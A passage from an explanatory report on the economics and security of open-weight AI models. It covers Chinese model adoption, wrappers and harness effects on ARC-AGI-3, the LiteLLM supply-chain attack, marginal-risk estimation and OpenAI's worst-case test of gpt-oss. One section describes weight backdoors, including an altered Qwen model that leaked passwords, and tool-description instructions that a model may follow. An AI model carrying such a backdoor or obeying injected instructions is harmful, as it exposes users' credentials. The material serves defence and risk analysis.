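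Airbnb and Anysphere both adapted a model to their own work, which they could not have done with an unmodified hosted model. Anysphere also avoided the cost of training a base model, so it could sell its own model without first becoming a large AI laboratory. DoorDash's answer suggests a smaller benefit. A company that can replace most of its models almost at once would lose little if any one of them disappeared, as long as a similar one remained available.

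### Prices and usage shares

Uren (2026) reports in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. The committees did not assess the cost of running models privately, so we can't work out Airbnb's savings from this figure. The figure is also a maximum and does not account for differences in quality.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared prices, test scores and usage on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. They found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average but still handled roughly 80 per cent of the tokens. They estimated that customers worldwide could save about 25 billion dollars a year by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and better. This estimate assumes that test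 scores capture what customers want, but a company may reasonably pay more for reliability, support or a supplier it trusts.

By July 2026, Chinese models accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter, according to a Bloomberg figure in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Another estimate was 63 per cent for the first week of July, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier. In August, 60 per cent of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. The August figure includes open-weight models from any country, unlike the July figures, which count only Chinese models.

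OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run models on their own infrastructure. Spending records can miss this use too, since Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to Chinese developers. The committees warn that data on spending through services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But the figures could also overstate it, because they leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's customers probably compare prices more than most. Nobody knows which error is larger.

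Token counts do not distinguish routine summaries from difficult programming. At Vercel, open models led in token count, while Anthropic led in spending. Some of the growth in open-model use may also be work that customers would not have paid a closed model to do. Cheap models attract use, but usage shares do not measure how much of that use would otherwise have gone to closed models.

The Trump administration is considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Disclosure would reveal some of the private use missing from OpenRouter's data, but a list of company names would not show how much each company relies on the models.

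### Who gains market power

Open weights reduce the power of companies that sell closed models, because customers can threaten to switch to open ones. They do less to spread the ability to build new models. In a study of more than 348,000 models on Hugging Face, Cailean Osborne and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the models received 99 per cent of the downloads, while more than 70 per cent had no downloads. Thousands of people may adapt models, but most start from models built by a few laboratories.

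Many of those laboratories are now Chinese. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees found Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one copy can serve millions of people and another can sit unused. The dependence extends beyond America. In India, Sarvam, a company with backing to build a national model, has faced criticism for reselling DeepSeek's model, according to Constantin.

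The committees' chairmen compare the situation to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is weak for a model that a company can replace in an afternoon, but stronger for one hidden inside another product, as Kimi was inside Cursor, because customers may not know they depend on it.

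A Chinese developer cannot withdraw a copy that Airbnb already has, but it can stop publishing new versions or change the terms. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China point out that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. They also say that state investment and subsidised computing power help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. If that support ended, prices might rise. Companies could keep their old models, but these would fall further behind newer ones each year.

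China gains from openness in other ways. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says China's wide use of AI in factories and logistics generates data that improves the models, according to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. But developers don't automatically get data from models that people download abroad. Alibaba, for example, can't learn from Airbnb guests' conversations unless Airbnb chooses to share them.

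The Chinese laboratories may depend on American ones. The committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used false accounts and proxy networks to distil American models. If so, the developers of closed models indirectly paid for some of the work behind their cheap open competitors. Customers benefit from the lower prices now, but American developers may have less reason to pay for the next advance if others can copy it cheaply.

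Owners of computing power also gain, because most users of the largest open models have to rent it. Several hosts can offer the same open-weight model and compete on price, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. But the hosts still need chips and data centres, which a few companies supply. People who run small models at home, as members of r/LocalLLaMA do, avoid much of this dependence.

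Open weights have given more people control over how they use and adapt AI, but few organisations can build the next leading model. Buyers are still better off with several laboratories that publish their models than with several that only sell access, as long as those laboratories keep publishing. The committees want to reduce the reliance on China with an American open-weight programme that would offer developers public computing power, government customers and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren argues that companies will keep turning to Chinese models until they have a good alternative, so this programme would address the dependence more directly than a warning to companies.

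### How much would survive restricted access

The proposals for selective release would leave most models open. The loss from restricting one model is therefore the difference between what people could do with its weights and what they could do with the best remaining option, which might be an API, a sandbox or a slightly weaker open model. That loss would have been close to zero for the Stanford researchers who simplified preference training, but it could be very large for researchers studying an ability that only the strongest models have.

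A trial could measure how much access to a model's weights helps research. A developer that plans to publish a model in six months could invite research proposals now and randomly assign the accepted ones to three groups. One would receive the weights, another would work in a sandbox that exposes the model's activations, and the third would use an API with fine-tuning. All three would get the same computing power. Independent reviewers could then compare how many projects each group finished, how long they took and whether others could reproduce the results. A leak from the first group would still matter, but less than if the developer had never meant to publish the model.

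The trial would miss people who never apply, such as a hobbyist who downloads a model and fixes a problem nobody else had noticed. Researchers could estimate what these people contribute by comparing how many new tools, altered models and papers appear while a model is available only as a hosted service and after its weights are released. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only about two weeks, which is too short for a useful comparison.

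Information is missing on what companies would have used instead of open models. The disclosure the Trump administration is considering could include the cost of the closest alternative, any loss in quality and the time needed to switch. DoorDash has already given the committees an estimate of its switching time. With the other two figures from a broad sample of companies, economists could calculate how much open weights save compared with hosted access, and how much of that saving comes from low Chinese prices.

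## Open-source wrappers and what spreads through them

Companies like Airbnb and the hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA use open models through wrapper software that other people have published. Because programmers can read and correct this code, the industry letter's comparison with open-source software fits wrappers much better than it fits models. Wrappers can spread both useful methods and malware to thousands of projects within days.

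### What a wrapper does

Strands Agents is an open-source framework from Amazon for building agents. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the framework's developers had Opus 5, a closed Anthropic model, play ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. Their published code works in rounds.

1. The wrapper writes out the game board as text, saves it in one file and adds it to another that contains the history of the game.
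2. It starts the model with a standing prompt and a few tools for searching files, editing them and running short programs.
3. The model looks through the history, tests ideas by writing programs, and puts its next moves in a file.
4. If the file is missing, the wrapper sends a reminder. If the model service is too busy to answer, the wrapper tries again.
5. The wrapper checks that the moves are valid, plays them and records the results.

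The code creates a fresh agent for every round, so the files are its only memory. Over 25 games, the model wrote 734 programs.

A wrapper that connects a model to more than a game also needs permission checks. A library's assistant might search the catalogue freely but change a borrower's record only after a librarian approves. Because the wrapper carries out every action, its checks still work when the model makes a bad request. If something still goes wrong, the library can use the wrapper's log to find out what happened.

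### How one project's work reaches many others

The Strands developers took the idea of a searchable history file from PRO-LONG, a research harness. Its makers found that a model that looks up only the relevant parts of the history uses 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has also used PRO-LONG, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For a public contest, ARC Prize (2026) offers a template based on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and encourages entrants to copy and improve the template or another entry.

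People also copy a project when they dislike its direction. Lee and colleagues describe how a member of r/LocalLLaMA, tired of updates that broke things in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, made a separate, more stable version called KoboldCpp. In another case, members complained that nobody had a consistent way to test systems that look up documents before answering, and one of them then built a toolkit for this called AutoRAG.

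A shared protocol spreads a practice more widely than copied code does. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. The owner of a tool, such as a calendar or a database, writes a small program called an MCP server, which lists what the tool can do and what information it needs. Any wrapper that supports the protocol can fetch this list, pass it to the model and send the model's requests back to the server. With the protocol, connecting 8 wrappers to 50 tools requires 58 pieces of software, one for each wrapper and each tool, instead of as many as 400 separate connectors.

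Model providers expect requests in different formats, so a developer who writes directly for one provider has to rewrite part of the program to use another. LiteLLM, an open-source wrapper, accepts requests in a single format and translates them for hundreds of open and closed models. The developer can then often switch models just by changing a name in the settings.

This makes it easier to leave an expensive supplier. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* But a program may work poorly with a new model, because developers tune prompts and memory to the quirks of a particular one. This may help explain why DoorDash expected some replacements to take six months.

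### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize repeated the test at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
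|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores were 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, and the higher one cost less. Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness.

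The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

OpenAI had already studied this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose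 from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

These results show that a score depends on both the model and the harness, but not that a good harness can make any model strong. Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with a similar kind of memory, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra probably comes from the models. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which mixes the effects of the model and the harness because Sol got that score with the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison in its own launch coverage.

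We also can't tell from these games how much a harness would help with a real task, such as finding flaws in a company's network, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached AGI.

The 99.9 per cent also depends partly on Astra's hidden reasoning, which no open wrapper can supply because only OpenAI can read it. A wrapper can request that OpenAI's service preserve the reasoning but cannot move it to another company's model. People who run an open-weight model themselves can save all the text it produces, including its reasoning.

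Strands Agents reports an even larger jump for Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. This claim needs more caution because it comes from the framework's own developers. They used 25 games, the same number as in the public set, while ARC Prize keeps the games for its main leaderboard private. One contest entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. The same entrant built extra machinery around gpt-oss-120b but got the best run with all of it switched off, so adding to a wrapper does not necessarily improve it.

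### How malware reached LiteLLM's users

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of packages for the Python programming language. The attack began in a different project. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain what they believe happened at LiteLLM, the company they run.

- LiteLLM used a program called Trivy to scan its own code for security problems. It always installed the latest Trivy instead of a fixed version, and so picked up one that attackers had altered.
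- The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that publish LiteLLM, where long-lived passwords for publishing were available to every program.
- The altered scanner took those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched each computer for passwords, cloud accounts and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In the second version, it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM (Schneier, *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious versions of another package, telnyx, to the same Trivy problem.

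LiteLLM's popularity made the attack worse. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, which found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes. The analysis also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which had no version restriction that would have kept the malware out. Some people therefore installed a malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, because an agent framework or MCP server installed it for them.

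The number of victims is unknown. Automated systems download the same package many times, so the 46,996 downloads could have come from far fewer organisations. The length of the attack is also disputed. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the block at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. If NHS Digital is right, the download count may be too low because it covers only 46 minutes.

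Openness helped less than we might expect. The malware was only in LiteLLM's finished packages, which few people inspect, so a volunteer who read every line of the public source code would have found nothing wrong. Outsiders raised the alarm quickly, but FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that the project owner's account closed the public warning and that hundreds of bots buried the discussion. FutureSearch, the group that first reported the malware to PyPI, concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the account.

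LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program and everything it needs, did not pick up the new packages because it specified exact versions of its components, a practice called pinning. This protected the people who used the image. However, a project that never updates its pinned versions also misses security fixes. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software so that somebody has a chance to notice a problem first, which depends on others installing those versions sooner.

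LiteLLM also separated its scanning from its publishing and began to replace permanent passwords with short-lived ones. It released a clean version on 30 March.

### Backdoors in the weights

People could read the malware in LiteLLM by opening the package. A backdoor in a model is harder to find. It consists of small changes to the weights that make the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, so tests without that trigger show nothing unusual.

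ProjectDiscovery needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to make the altered Qwen model that leaked a project's passwords, according to Help Net Security. In another 2026 study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe hid a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall facts. The attack, which they called BadEngram, changed about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters in one experiment. Both teams were demonstrating what an attacker could do, and they reported no victims.

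ProjectDiscovery ran its altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source programming tool. A backdoor of this kind does little harm until a wrapper gives the model files to read and a way to send them. A wrapper that keeps passwords out of the model's reach would limit the damage even if nobody found the backdoor. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security recommends running open-weight models in a harness that isolates them from other systems, according to IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* He also warns that people in a hurry install harnesses without inspecting them.

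Opening some model files can run hidden code that attacks the computer before the model produces any text. This can happen with Pickle, a Python format that developers have often used to distribute models. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numerical weights and a description of them, which removes this danger but doesn't prevent backdoors in the weights.

Attackers can also exploit the connections between wrappers and tools. A wrapper usually includes each tool's description in the model's input, so a dishonest tool provider can put instructions there that the model may follow. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists MCP, agent software and models together as supply-chain threats. Grouping them makes sense because a user who checks only one can still receive malware through another.

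### What a signature can prove

Microsoft and Nvidia published their guidance for businesses on 16 October 2026. Scovetta (2026) introduced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance divides the dangers into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types. Its first advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a model came from before testing what it does.

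Cryptographic signing is the recommended way to do this. The developer runs the weights through a function H that turns any file into a short fingerprint, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint:

signature = Sign(secret key, H(weights))

A user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and uses the developer's public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints differ and the check fails. This would catch a tampered copy passed off as the original, even if tests miss the backdoor. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to record its integrity as an unresolved risk.

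A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the file is safe. The signature will still be valid if the developer trained the model on poisoned data or deliberately added a backdoor. Outsiders can rarely rule out either problem without access to the training data.

Signing is also awkward for open models because people modify and reshare them. A legitimate improvement changes a model's fingerprint just as an attack does, so everyone who compresses or fine-tunes a model would have to sign their own version. Users would then have to decide whether to trust a stranger who made one of the 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3.

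LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, so users can detect a fake release even if attackers steal its publishing passwords again. This works only if LiteLLM keeps the signing key out of attackers' reach and users check the signatures.

Some companies want to control where a model runs. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, though its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Such a lock might help a developer who shares weights with selected customers, but it cannot protect weights that anyone can already download without one.

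After checking a model's origin, a company still has to test how the model behaves. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and training tools developed with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The research company Artificial Analysis uses the same list of risks in a public ranking of open and closed models. It tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a developer cannot do well by making a model refuse everything. But a test can reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia accept that checks before deployment will miss some problems, and advise companies to keep filters, access limits and human oversight in place afterwards.

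### Could anyone restrict a general-purpose wrapper?

A wrapper that makes models more capable can do the same for a criminal's model. Restricting wrappers would be difficult, though, because the same code usually works with open and closed models. Strands Agents used a closed model for its games, and LiteLLM's customers may send one request to Anthropic and the next to a copy of Kimi on their own servers. A rule on wrappers aimed at people who misuse open weights would affect all of these users.

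A restriction on wrappers would also be easy to get around. Few people could afford to replace a leading model they can't download, but a wrapper takes little work to imitate. PRO-LONG's main idea is to keep the history in a file and search it when needed, and a competent programmer could write a rough version from that description alone. Members of r/LocalLLaMA feared that if trusted sites stopped offering open models, people would get them from less secure places. The same could happen with wrappers, and the LiteLLM attack shows why it matters where people get their software.

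Defenders would also lose useful tools. More than 35 companies have joined Nvidia in the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open models and agent harnesses for computer security, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in the alliance, but a harness that organises a search for flaws can help a system's owner repair them.

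A narrower rule could cover only wrappers that come with instructions and tools for attacking systems. Even these have legitimate users, since companies pay security testers to attack their networks and report what they find. The case for removal is strongest when a wrapper's makers advertise it to criminals, because the advertising makes their harmful intent plain.

To show that a general-purpose wrapper adds to harm, researchers would have to compare it with what an attacker could use instead. They could give the same open-weight model the same simulated break-ins with a bare loop that only passes commands back and forth, with the published wrapper, and with a wrapper that an ordinary programmer wrote in a week. In an invented example, the model completes 20 per cent of the break-ins with the bare loop, 50 per cent with the published wrapper and 48 per cent with the homemade one. Wrappers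 clearly matter here, but publishing this one adds only two percentage points for anyone who can program.

The result might be quite different for people who can't get a model running on their own. An easy interface could let them use one, so the trial should include beginners. Researchers should also give the model defensive tasks, because a wrapper that doubles the number of successful break-ins may also double the number of repairs.

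Real attacks could provide better evidence than a trial. Investigators could record which wrapper an attacker used, whether the attacker changed it, and which steps of the attack depended on it. If a hosting site removed that wrapper, researchers could look at later cases to see whether similar attacks became rarer or attackers switched to another wrapper.

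## How much risk a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. A scammer who wants a convincing letter could already hire a writer, adapt an old letter or ask a closed model. A new open-weight model adds to the risk only if it makes the fraud easier, cheaper or harder to stop. Supporters of open release can therefore admit that a model can do harm and still defend its publication, and critics have a definite claim to prove, which is that the release increases the risk. Both sides still have to agree on what to compare the model with, and the evidence for most comparisons is limited.

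### Six steps to an estimate

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. One of its examples is scam emails that appear to come from someone the victim knows.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the harm, the people who would cause it, their resources and their method. Here they might be unskilled criminals who leave the writing to a model.
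2. Estimate the existing risk. The analyst finds out how many people already lose money to such emails, and how much, without any help from open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings in email programs and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An email that the filters would catch anyway adds little, whoever wrote it. The analyst needs evidence that open models let more scams through, or make them more costly, than web searches, older software or closed models do.
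5. Judge how easily defenders can respond. They may be able to improve the filters, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how models or criminals will change.

The estimate of added risk depends heavily on the comparison in step 4. A model may add a lot to what a user can get from a web search, but almost nothing to what they can get from a closed model after bypassing its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want analysts to examine how well closed models' safeguards work before treating a closed release as the safe alternative.

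They applied the steps to two harms and reached opposite conclusions. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models in early 2024 to be low. Attackers had used automated search tools for years, and the team knew of no case in which open models had successfully replaced those tools. When the team showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both spotted the flaw. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to block such requests, because honest programmers make them too.

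Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share the tuned model with people who have no technical skill. Developers of closed models can filter such requests. Many open generators run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it too late to stop the generators from spreading. They recommended action against versions built to make such images, and against the images.

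The team's low estimate for software flaws depended on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 has found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, which is a good reason to repeat the analysis. The method is still useful, but the estimate was based on the models of early 2024.

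### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found six of the seven incomplete.

| Kind of misuse | An important gap in the study |
|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | How many the protections in email services and computers already stop |
| Malware | Evidence from real incidents, or a comparison with web searches and closed models |
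| Disinformation | The cost of spreading false content, which probably exceeds the cost of writing it |
| Biological weapons | A comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | A direct comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Fake sexual images of adults | A comparison with closed models and tools such as Photoshop |

Only the study of computer-generated child abuse images covered every step. Its researchers had a baseline because they had measured how common such images already were on the forums where people share them.

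The malware study in the table is the paper by Seger and colleagues, whose argument for withholding the most capable models covers much more than malware. Kapoor and colleagues argue that none of the six studies proves by itself that open models increase the danger, but they do not call any of them wrong. Nor does an incomplete study prove that the danger is small. Seger and colleagues were also writing mainly about future models, for which no record of incidents could exist. The six steps work best for models that people already use, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it.

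The framework has 25 authors, including employees of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which published or hosted open models. They acknowledge that it covers only known forms of deliberate misuse and provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release. Completing all six steps therefore may not settle whether to publish a model.

### An estimate with invented numbers

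Suppose that criminals try to break into the computers of town councils 1,000 times a year. They succeed in 2 per cent of attempts, and each success costs 5 million dollars. The expected damage is then

attempts × success rate × damage per success = 1,000 × 0.02 × 5 million = 100 million dollars a year

A developer is deciding whether to publish a model that would attract more attackers and help each of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

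| | Attempts | Success rate | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 2.0% | $100 million |
| Release, defences unchanged | 1,100 | 2.5% | $137.5 million |
| Release, councils improve their defences | 1,100 | 2.2% | $121 million |

The marginal risk is 21 million dollars a year, the difference between the last row and the first. An analyst who ignored the councils' response would get 37.5 million, and one who ignored the existing break-ins would attribute all 121 million to the model.

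The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If the final success rate could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent, the marginal risk ranges from 4.5 to 43 million dollars. Few tests of AI models can distinguish between success rates that close together.

Now suppose that a competitor published a slightly weaker model last month, which raised the expected damage to 118 million. The same release would then add only 3 million. The model is no safer than before, but most of the expected damage would now occur without it, so withholding it would prevent very little.

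### Small additions that accumulate

This last case leads to the objection that many small additions can amount to a large one. Bengio and colleagues raise it in the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, and Tse and colleagues share it. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the current expected damage by no more than 10 per cent, and every developer adds the full 10 per cent. If the expected damage starts at 100 million dollars, it is 100 × 1.1ⁿ million dollars after n releases.

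| Releases | Expected damage | Added by the latest release | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 million | $10 million | 10% |
| 2 | $121 million | $11 million | 21% |
| 4 | $146 million | $13 million | 46% |
| 8 | $214 million | $19 million | 114% |

All eight developers followed the rule, yet the damage more than doubled. The rule fails because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In practice the total might grow more slowly, since councils would fix some of their weaknesses between releases.

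A government could instead compare every release with a fixed starting point, or set a limit on the total. Either rule would account for risk that builds up across releases, but would be harsh on the last developer. If the limit is 200 million dollars, the eighth developer would not be allowed to publish, although its model adds only 19 million and the previous seven added 95 million in total.

Marginal risk and total risk are useful for different decisions. A single developer controls only its own model, so it can use marginal risk to judge what withholding the model would achieve. A government can influence all developers, so total risk matters more for its decisions. A developer that cites a low marginal risk may be right about its own release without having shown that the general practice of releasing models is safe.

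### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

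OpenAI first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and material that included questions prepared by experts. It trained another in computer security on 264 hacking puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not publish either version.

In biology, the team compared its altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and scored below it on the other three. It generally did better than the three open-weight models, though often by small margins. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests, in which the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored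 roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

In computer security, the extra training hardly helped. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

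OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model gives beginners meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

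That judgement depends heavily on the date. Alibaba released a Qwen3 Thinking model only 11 days before gpt-oss, and R1-0528 was about two months old. If OpenAI had published the same weights in April, they would have added more risk, because none of the three rivals was available then. A developer who tests a much stronger model today can also point to much stronger rivals.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The team did not fine-tune the three other models or give them the same tools, so a determined attacker could have got better results from them than the team did. Other weaknesses in the study could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the wrappers were simple, and the team did not try to put back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In computer security, the team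 compared gpt-oss only with o3. The study shows that gpt-oss was weak at hacking, but it did not measure whether gpt-oss was better at it than the open models already available.

OpenAI tested its own product, although SecureBio's involvement gives the biology results some independent support. Wallace and colleagues also accept the accumulation objection and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

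Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has since outscored o3, the closed model that served as their upper reference. Epoch AI's general index of AI capability puts Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and o3 at 147.3. The index does not measure biology or hacking separately, but these scores are reason enough not to apply the reassuring 2025 result to 2026 models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

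The capability lag is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. It matters for marginal risk because an open model that only matches what closed models could do months ago adds less risk than one that surpasses all existing models.

A programmer who writes as yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula:

lag = D − T

An open model's lag is the time from when a closed model first reached the same score to the open model's release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index in June 2026. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, and does not predict when an open model will reach 60.

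In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI estimated the lag using the organization's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

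Individual models can differ from the average. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored lower than Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had by 18 November 2025, so it was at least five months behind. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's ranges of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 (155.4 to 165.8) overlap. A change in the lag from three months to four could easily be noise.

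The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at computer security, using two kinds of test. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier.

Each narrow task requires a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI used 70 tasks, the easiest meant for people with a technical background but little security experience and the hardest for specialists with more than ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

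The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model in this field even when it was new.

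AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The ranges have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so an attacker might get somewhat better results from them.

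| Source and date | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
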